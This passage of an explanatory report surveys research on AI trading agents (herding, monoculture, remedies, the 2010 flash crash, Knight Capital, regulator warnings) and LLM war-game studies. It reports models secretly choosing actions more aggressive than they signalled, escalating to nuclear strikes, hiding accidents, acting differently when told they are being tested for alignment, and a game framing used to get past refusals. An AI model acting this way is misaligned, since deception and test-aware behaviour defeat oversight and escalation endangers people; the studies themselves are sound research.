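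Kazinnik told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that a group of agents can produce bad results even if each one is "well-behaved" on its own. No agent in this experiment broke a rule or had the goal of making the fund fail.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

Regulators worry that many firms will rely on the same few models (monoculture) and that this will lead many traders to make the same trade at once (herding). Markets can cope with many individual mistakes because one trader's mistake often cancels out another's. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that this argument assumes the mistakes are independent, which they may not be if the traders use the same model or similar training data.

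If N traders' errors have an average correlation of c, the variance of their average error is [(1 − c)/N + c] times the variance of one trader's error. Averaging across eight traders therefore cuts the variance to an eighth if their errors are independent (c = 0), but only to about 55% if c is 0.48. At that correlation, no number of traders can cut it below 48%.

That value of c comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), in which Ross, So and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each response that reflected the gap between an asset's price and its value, then compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike, and it made no clear difference whether two models came from the same company. But the 21 pairs they compared all came from the same seven models, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons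 would be. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Acting alike can be useful. Ross and colleagues put three of the models, one at a time, into a simulated market with random traders. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more trading the LLMs did, the more closely prices followed the true value, because the LLMs bought below that value and sold above it.

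The researchers then gave every LLM the same eight pieces of false commentary each round, all claiming that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When LLMs did all the trading, average pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

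The test was harsh because the commentary told the models to trade on the lower value, and no trader had a different source of news. Ross and colleagues have shown that a shared lie can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but not how often real traders would all believe the same lie.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which LLM agents herded less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. The same survey describes a simulation with up to 1,000 LLM investors, in which optimism spread from agent to agent and inflated bubbles. Agents' access to one another's opinions may affect herding as much as the model they use.

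### Which remedies work in the models?

The obvious remedy for monoculture is to have more AI companies. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested this in a simulated market for 20 large American stocks, where AI agents manage many clients' savings. The stock returns are based on real data from 1990 to 2022, and the AI companies' market shares are based on chatbot use in September 2026, when one company had 80.5%.

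At that level of concentration, the agents' opinions are equivalent to those of about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Having ten companies of equal size would raise that number only slightly, because models from different companies also produce similar opinions. Even with perfect diversity, the number would be only 3.5.

But the whole market fell because of automatic safety rules, not shared opinions. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so similar opinions mostly move money between companies. Under the safety rules, some of Kohli's agents sell when prices become more volatile, and some halve a client's investments after a 15% loss. Clients also talk to their agents more on dramatic days, which leads to more trading. Each rule is sensible for one client, but many clients following similar rules will all sell at once.

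Kohli measured the damage as the five-day market fall, caused by the agents' own selling, that was exceeded in only 1% of cases. With agents managing 5% of the market, the fall was about 1.4%. Agents that checked and traded constantly did roughly one and a half to two times as much damage as an older kind of automated adviser that traded on the same views but reviewed each client once a month.

| Remedy | Change in worst-case selling |
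|---|---|
| Ten equal AI companies instead of one dominant one | No clear change |
| Much more personalised advice | 6% more |
| Strong random variation in the agents' opinions | 12% more |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% less |
| A cap on the agents' trading on busy days | 35% less |
| Varying the safety rules between clients | 52% less |
| The last three together | 63% less |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. Varying the rules was the best remedy when volatility triggered the agents' selling, and slower trading was best when losses triggered it.

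Having more AI companies did help when one company's model went wrong. A burst of false pessimism in the dominant company's model lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it hit the model of one of ten equal companies. When the false information reached every model, having more companies made no difference.

Kohli also replayed past crises with AI agents added. Agents managing a tenth of the market would have deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, on top of an actual fall of about 40% in those shares. The three remedies together reduced the extra fall to 2.5 points, though with a wide margin of error. In the slower crash of 2008, the market fell slightly less with the agents, because they sold early and began buying again before the bottom. AI agents may therefore be most dangerous in sudden panics.

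These remedies are cheap and don't require a wiser AI. But an individual firm has little reason to adopt them for the market's sake, and its clients may not want an agent that sells more slowly than others, so a regulator would probably have to impose them.

Using a game-theoretic model built with Andreas Uthemann, Danielsson (2024) also finds that shared data and speed make crises faster and more severe. Danielsson proposes that financial authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of private firms, and set up emergency support that starts automatically. If a crisis takes minutes, officials who need a weekend to arrange a rescue could be too late.

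### From simulated markets to real ones

All these markets are much simpler than real ones. Dou and colleagues' asset lasts for one period, Ross and colleagues' market trades a single asset, and Kohli's agents follow fixed rules rather than being LLMs. Kohli also leaves out traders who would anticipate the agents' selling. They might buy the cheap shares and calm the market, or sell first and make the fall worse.

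Dou and colleagues also gave every speculator the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes collusion easier. Real trading firms keep their methods secret and compete to improve them, although many could still buy their algorithms from the same supplier.

In most of these simulations, nobody investigates, fines or bans anyone. Kohli's simulation halts trading after a 7% fall, but no client complains and no manager switches an agent off. The results are best read as what might happen if institutions did nothing.

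It is also uncertain how long the algorithms would take to learn to collude in a real market. Frick's algorithms needed 50,000 periods, which would be about 200 years if each period were a trading day, or 14 hours if each were a second. Firms can also train agents in simulation before using them, but the re-matching test suggests that these agents may be less well adapted to their real rivals.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, looked for signs of monoculture in the filings of real American funds. They compared 601 funds whose advisers said they used AI with 1,422 whose advisers didn't mention it. The AI group's returns moved together slightly less than the others', but its sales overlapped slightly more during market stress in March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025. Both differences could be due to chance.

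This is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out the danger. When Meng and Chen used a second model to identify which advisers had disclosed AI use, its classifications often differed from the first model's. Two advisers who both mention AI may also use quite different systems. A proper test would need records of which model each fund used, when and for what purpose, and whether a person overruled it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that none of the studies it reviewed has recorded AI agents coordinating across firms in a live market.

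## Simulated military crises run by language models

Researchers have tested the military scenario, like the financial one, in simulations, where they put AI models in charge of imaginary countries. The models often escalate, sometimes to nuclear weapons. But how far they escalate depends heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the instructions, and few of the studies include people facing the same crisis.

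### The first war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight nations, all controlled by copies of the same LLM. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to keep it. On each of 14 days, every nation wrote private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. Another LLM described the consequences before the next day began.

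The team tested five models from three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, even without provocation, and they tended to build up their armed forces. None de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02.

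Nuclear attacks were a tiny share of most models' actions. They made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. But GPT-3.5's eight nations took more than 500 actions per game, so that share came to 1.2 nuclear attacks per game. GPT-4-Base, a raw version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, was by far the most violent model. It launched about 20 nuclear attacks per game, once giving "We have it! Let's use it" as its reasoning.

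Rivera and colleagues call the study an illustrative proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

### A nuclear crisis with room to lie

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategy professor Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much bigger army.

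Every turn has three steps. Each model first assesses the situation, including how honest its opponent has been, and then predicts the opponent's next move. Finally, it signals what it says it will do and privately chooses an action, which can be different. Both sides act at the same time and learn what the other signalled and did only afterwards.

The 30 possible actions form an escalation ladder adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. Eight are concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 run from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and the last ten involve nuclear weapons. Each action has a score between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only the descriptions. Territory shifts towards whichever side acts more aggressively, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins.

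The models gained an advantage by acting differently from what they had signalled. Claude did what it had signalled 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but when they were higher it went further than it had signalled in 60% to 70% of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, at 75%, but this often hurt it because its restraint became predictable to opponents.

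The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level. Each model has 14 results because its game against itself counts twice.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

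None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The most accommodating option they chose was returning their forces to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of their choices.

### What the 95% figure means

The study's best-known figure, 95%, has been reported in two ways. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applies it to signalling in the title, then quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. The paper contains both claims, and both fit its data. Only one of the 42 results falls short of nuclear signalling, so both sides signalled in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. At least one side also reached the level that Payne calls tactical use in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which never went beyond signalling.

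But "tactical use" is a misleading name for that level, because it covers every score of 450 or more, including two higher-scoring options that are only threats. In one, a state targets its enemy's cities and demands surrender. In the other, it prepares a strategic strike as a last warning. Payne counts three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with actual nuclear use may therefore be somewhat below 95%, though it is still very high.

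### Deadlines and accidents

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of them ended well before the deadline. If neither side had won by then, the side holding more territory won. Deadlines affected GPT-5.2's play more than that of the other models. Without a deadline, it lost all four of its games against other models and reached the 450 level once in six results. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Just before one deadline, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

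The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the stories in the deadline games were also more frightening. In one, the enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack and "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". In another, defeat means prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

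Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game with the imminent-attack scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulates accidents. Under this rule, any action from nuclear signalling upwards has a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. GPT-5.2 chose a last warning in one game and a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into all-out war. The tactical strikes moved up three rungs, the most the rule allows. Some of the paper's footnotes describe both outcomes as GPT-5.2's choices, but its main text is clear that they weren't.

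This only partly defends GPT-5.2, because it chose to fire several nuclear weapons. It described those strikes as limited to military targets and never chose the option of attacking cities.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions included a suggestion to consider telling opponents about an accident, but none of the models did, and opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. The radar fault in the military version of the dystopia starts a war in a similar way.

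### A game that rewards escalation

The rules explain some of this behaviour, and a model that never concedes may be playing the game well. The more aggressive side gains territory, so a concession usually gives ground to the enemy. Threats of a strategic strike shift less territory until one side has used a nuclear weapon. Mutual destruction happens only if both sides choose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that launches alone can win. In reality, the victim could fire back from its submarines. The score doesn't include civilian deaths, and according to the briefings, allies will defect if a side backs down.

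Leo Keay similarly argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran simulations of specific conflicts, such as one between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier war games. Nuclear weapons were still used, usually when one side was about to lose the war but before its survival as a state was at risk. Their use was mostly limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. However, Keay gives no figures, and even a limited nuclear war over Taiwan would be a catastrophe.

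### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the American government. Their benchmark, published in August, has 151 scenarios. Half are crises that could escalate, and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied which real country the decision-maker represented, sometimes added sentences that increased the pressure, and gave every version to eight models five times each, producing about 380,000 answers.

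In each crisis, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

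GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, with very different results, partly because a crisis involves many decisions. A low rate of nuclear use in single answers can still mean a high risk over a whole crisis. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in each of 30 independent decisions, the chance of at least one use would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Payne's rules and stories probably account for much of the remaining difference.

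The answers were also unstable. When a model got the same crisis question five times, with only the order of the options changed, it gave the same answer every time in 43% of cases. In 24% of cases it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others, so an officer who asked only once could get a threat of nuclear war largely by chance. Consistency didn't guarantee caution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model in crises, chose both nuclear use and no escalation more often than any other model.

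Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account. Telling a model that its country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible had a smaller effect, clearly raising the share of nuclear options for three models by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

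### Changing only the wording

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave language models the same crisis in different languages. The model advises a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest for a fictional resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and its rival can't retaliate. Depending on the version, Alpha is losing, level or already winning comfortably, and a launch guarantees victory. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and it never mentions civilians or ethics. Nine models each faced every version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

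| Share of runs that ended in a launch | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, already winning | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, already winning | 100% | 97% |

All three Claude models and Gemini Pro were more restrained in Japanese in at least one situation. Other languages didn't always help, and Gemini Pro launched in every French and Portuguese run when Alpha was already winning. The other five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 68% of runs whatever the language or situation.

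In a further test, the language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. In a scenario where it was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when given an English prompt and told to do all its analysis in English. Given the same prompt but told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. In the ordinary English runs of that scenario, Sonnet launched once in the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 times in the other 17. This doesn't prove that moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produced the reasoning and the decision together.

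Touchent presented the task as a board game because some models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This framing makes the launch rates hard to interpret, because a model might launch only to win a game in which nobody dies. Rivera and colleagues avoided this problem by telling their models that their actions would have real consequences.

Models may also behave better when they are told that their values are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their willingness to start a full-scale war from 0 to 100 in 32 situations. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values". Every model's score dropped.

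The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the most influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support for the war. The weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. An army that tests a model with questions that are obviously about safety could therefore buy a more warlike model than it expects.

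### Can better instructions prevent escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether a few words could also make a model less aggressive. They used a version of Rivera and colleagues' game that began in peace, and Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they asked the model to think privately about how to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. The number of nuclear attacks in ten games fell from about six to none. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers, which many users can do by changing a setting, cut the score by 48%.

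Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. Their result shows that escalation isn't a fixed trait of these models, and their remedy, an instruction, is easy to add. But they tested one small model in one scenario, and even with the instruction, its escalation score rose during the game and averaged 6.5 on the last day.

They also didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals, which matters if an enemy's model has no such instruction. Payne's open-ended games suggest that restraint could then lead to defeat, since GPT-5.2 showed the most restraint and lost every game against another model. This illustrates the argument from competitive selection, because a general who believed the games were realistic would have a reason to delete the instruction. However, Payne's rules favour aggression more than the real world does.

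### Would people do the same?

Most of these studies have no human players, so they can't show whether AI is more dangerous than the people it would advise or replace. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious, but their own war games had no human players.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) makes the closest comparison between language models and human experts. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same crisis. Of the 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

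The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless someone fired at them, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets. Payne says the study found LLMs significantly more aggressive than people, but its results don't support so strong a claim. The simulated teams argued much less than real ones. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, didn't significantly change their decisions.

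*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with American graduate students in four simulations, including disputes over Taiwan and Greenland. Each model got the same briefings and options as the students. Depending on the model, its choices matched the students' 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Part of this drop may be because the wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, had only one round.

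Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The increase was largest for Claude and Gemini, relatively small for ChatGPT, and in between for the students. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, even as they escalated, so their explanations are poor evidence that their decisions were peaceful. It is also unclear how much the models should agree with the students, because only one student team played each country, and a second team might have disagreed with the first just as often as the models did.

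*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices in a simulated crisis over Greenland with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. The models in Payne's games look reckless compared with real governments, none of which has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But Payne points out that this record covers only 80 years and may partly reflect luck.

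### General models with narrow orders

These experiments don't show that specialisation causes escalation, because all the models were general-purpose and none of the studies compared one with a version trained for war. The most violent model in Rivera and colleagues' study was GPT-4-Base, which hadn't been trained for any particular purpose, while the models trained to be helpful and harmless escalated much less. Extra training can therefore reduce escalation, depending on what it rewards. The danger is that a military customer might remove that restraint, for example by fine-tuning a model to refuse less.

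The experiments provide more evidence about narrow orders. Touchent told models only to win, and most launched nuclear weapons at a defenceless country that they had already beaten. He didn't test the same prompt with a wider goal, so the order to win may not be the cause. Lamparth and colleagues ran their simulations with and without three priorities from the president: protect American troops, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. With the priorities, GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire, even though the third priority was to avoid escalation.

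Nobody in these studies proposes letting an LLM launch nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will keep control of that decision. A model could still influence the decision by choosing which options a commander sees. How much that matters depends on whether officers question the advice, and simulations without officers can't test this.

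## AI already used in finance

Real markets can show how firms, regulators and customers react when software goes wrong, which simulated markets can't. Trading programs have bought and sold for decades without a person approving each order. American regulators investigated two of their failures, in 2010 and 2012, in unusual detail. Neither failure involved AI that learns, but in both, a program kept following a narrow instruction after the instruction had stopped making sense.

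### The flash crash

At 2.32pm on 6 May 2010, an American fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini futures to protect itself against a fall in share prices. These contracts, which track the S&P 500 index of large American companies, were worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the fund manager's computer program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

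The program used trading volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb the sale, but that proxy failed that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and rapidly passed them to one another, and each pass counted as volume. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If the same contracts then changed hands twice as often, it would try to sell 9,000, although no new buyer had appeared.

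The E-mini fell 3% in four minutes, then another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Many firms' systems stopped trading in case their data was wrong, which left some shares with almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were at prices at least 60% higher or lower than moments earlier. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close.

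At 2.45pm the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by about 3pm most shares were near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The same fund manager had made a similar sale within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that considered price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, but about 20 minutes in the flash crash. This is a rare real example of a broader objective apparently preventing harm, though the comparison is imperfect because investors were already nervous about Greek debt on 6 May. The cause of the crash is also disputed. The exchange's owner argued that the sale was too small a share of trading to have caused it, and American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had been placing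 large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, the new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg, and the switch still turned on that function on the eighth server.

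Power Peg sent out small orders until it had filled a customer's larger one. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares bought or sold, so the old function kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled. That morning it received 212 customer orders and, in about 45 minutes, made more than four million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. Engineers made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

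Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It survived only because investors put in $400 million a few days later. A rival, Getco, merged with it the next year. Before trading began, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Most of the loss fell on Knight's own shareholders, while whoever traded against it gained. This gives firms a strong reason to test their software, and it makes Knight a poor example of harm to people outside the trades. People have also caused far larger losses without a software fault. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on the unauthorised positions of one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. But Kerviel built up his positions over months, so his managers had many more chances to stop him than Knight's did.

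### Circuit breakers and other repairs

A circuit breaker stops trading automatically after a large price move, so that people can check what is happening and buyers can return. The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but they took effect only after a fall of at least 10% and didn't stop the flash crash. Under the rules since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous close stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

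Regulators also added price limits for individual shares. For most large companies, nobody can trade at a price more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Other rules banned the placeholder quotes that had allowed trades at a cent.

These measures have worked fairly well, but with side effects. The market-wide breakers tripped on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth, which probably prolonged the confusion. In January 2016, China introduced a breaker that closed its market after a 7% fall. The breaker tripped twice in four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before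 it closed the market, and the authorities then suspended it.

The SEC had also passed a rule in 2010 that required brokers to have automatic checks on their orders, including limits on how much money they could put at risk. Knight was already subject to this rule when it failed in 2012. The SEC found Knight's checks inadequate and fined the firm $12 million, in the first case under the rule.

### How far AI agents have spread

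The most detailed recent figures on AI agents in finance come from Britain. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms were using AI. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 75% were using it and another 10% planned to within three years. Adoption therefore seems slightly ahead of what firms had planned, although the two surveys covered different firms.

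The detailed questions about agents went to a smaller group of 105 firms. A firm could report more than one kind:

| What the firm's agents can do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Act within rules set in advance | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live supervision | 2% |

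The most common agents help staff with office work and coding, so the 80% figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The 2% is about two firms. No more than 9% of firms expected to have agents executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year.

*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a *Financial Times* report, says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. The fully automated pension fund in the financial version of the dystopia is therefore still well beyond normal practice, although conventional trading programs will go on executing orders at very high speed.

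The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a worldwide survey from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives a similar picture, with 81% of firms adopting AI and newer financial technology companies ahead of established ones. Retail Banker International reports that 52% were experimenting with agents. Only about 21% had got past the pilot stage, according to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*. That is far below the British figure of 80%, perhaps because the British survey counts any agent that supports a decision. Firms keen on AI may also have been more willing to answer its detailed questions.

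Both surveys rely on firms' own reports and count firms rather than the money their agents control, so one very large fund could matter more than 50 small ones. An agent that acts "within rules set in advance" is also only as safe as those rules, and Knight's software was supposed to have limits too. Although 94% of the British firms had a company-wide AI policy, only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously.

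### What central bankers fear

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in June 2026 that trading agents could make markets more volatile if they all reacted the same way. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she thought new regulation might be necessary. She also compared AI models to teenagers, because they lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching.

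Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has named collusion as another risk. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his concern that agents could also threaten liquidity. Conventional trading programs threatened liquidity in 2010, when many of them stopped trading at the same moment.

The warning closest to the dystopian scenario came from Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In February 2025 he predicted that agents told to maximise profit might converge on "coordinated market manipulation, potentially fueling asset bubbles and crashes", according to InvestmentNews. He returned to the subject in November 2026 in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). He warned that monoculture could make traders react alike, according to EconoTimes'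 *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). But he also said that generative AI wasn't yet widely used for autonomous trading.

Barr's other concern was bank runs. Many customers leave savings in low-interest accounts because moving the money is a nuisance. An AI agent could move it for them whenever another bank offered a slightly better rate or their own bank looked weak. Each customer would benefit, but the bank would lose a stable source of funding. Bank runs can already happen quickly because customers can move money by phone. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next morning. Agents could leave regulators even less time to respond.

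A circuit breaker would be less useful for bank withdrawals than for stock trading. Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to sell a share, but a bank that suspends withdrawals confirms its customers' fears. Banks can slow agents in other ways. Barr said that large banks had found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them, and some institutions have restricted automated access by outsiders. These restrictions protect customers from fraud, but they also protect the banks' cheap deposits from competition.

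Reliance on a few suppliers is a problem even when agents have no power to trade. In the British survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of firms' relationships with such providers. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems well, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also expresses concern about "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". In July 2024, a bad update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks. Such a failure could be very costly, but it does not involve an AI system pursuing profit too narrowly.

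Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as an important risk to the financial system. Their worries included cyberattacks, complicated borrowing by AI companies and a fall in AI share prices. A crash in AI shares could ruin many people even if every trading agent behaved perfectly.

### How seriously to take the warnings

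The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents show how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee thought faster movements of money could cause trouble even if each system worked as intended. But the committee considered agents to be in only limited use so far in systemically important functions, the ones whose failure could damage the whole financial system.

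Central bankers' job includes anticipating risks, so their warnings aren't evidence that the harm is likely. The warnings also aren't fully independent of the simulations. The *Financial Times* report, for instance, illustrated the danger of collusion with the work of Dou and colleagues. Nobody has shown that AI agents have caused a bank run or a market crash, and the surveys suggest one reason is that few firms have given them the necessary authority.

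That could change quickly. In *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden notes that the length of the software tasks that the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, it would grow eightfold in a year. Firms hold back partly because the models lack skill and partly because they worry about who pays for a mistake, but the pressure to delegate to AI will grow if rivals start making money that way.

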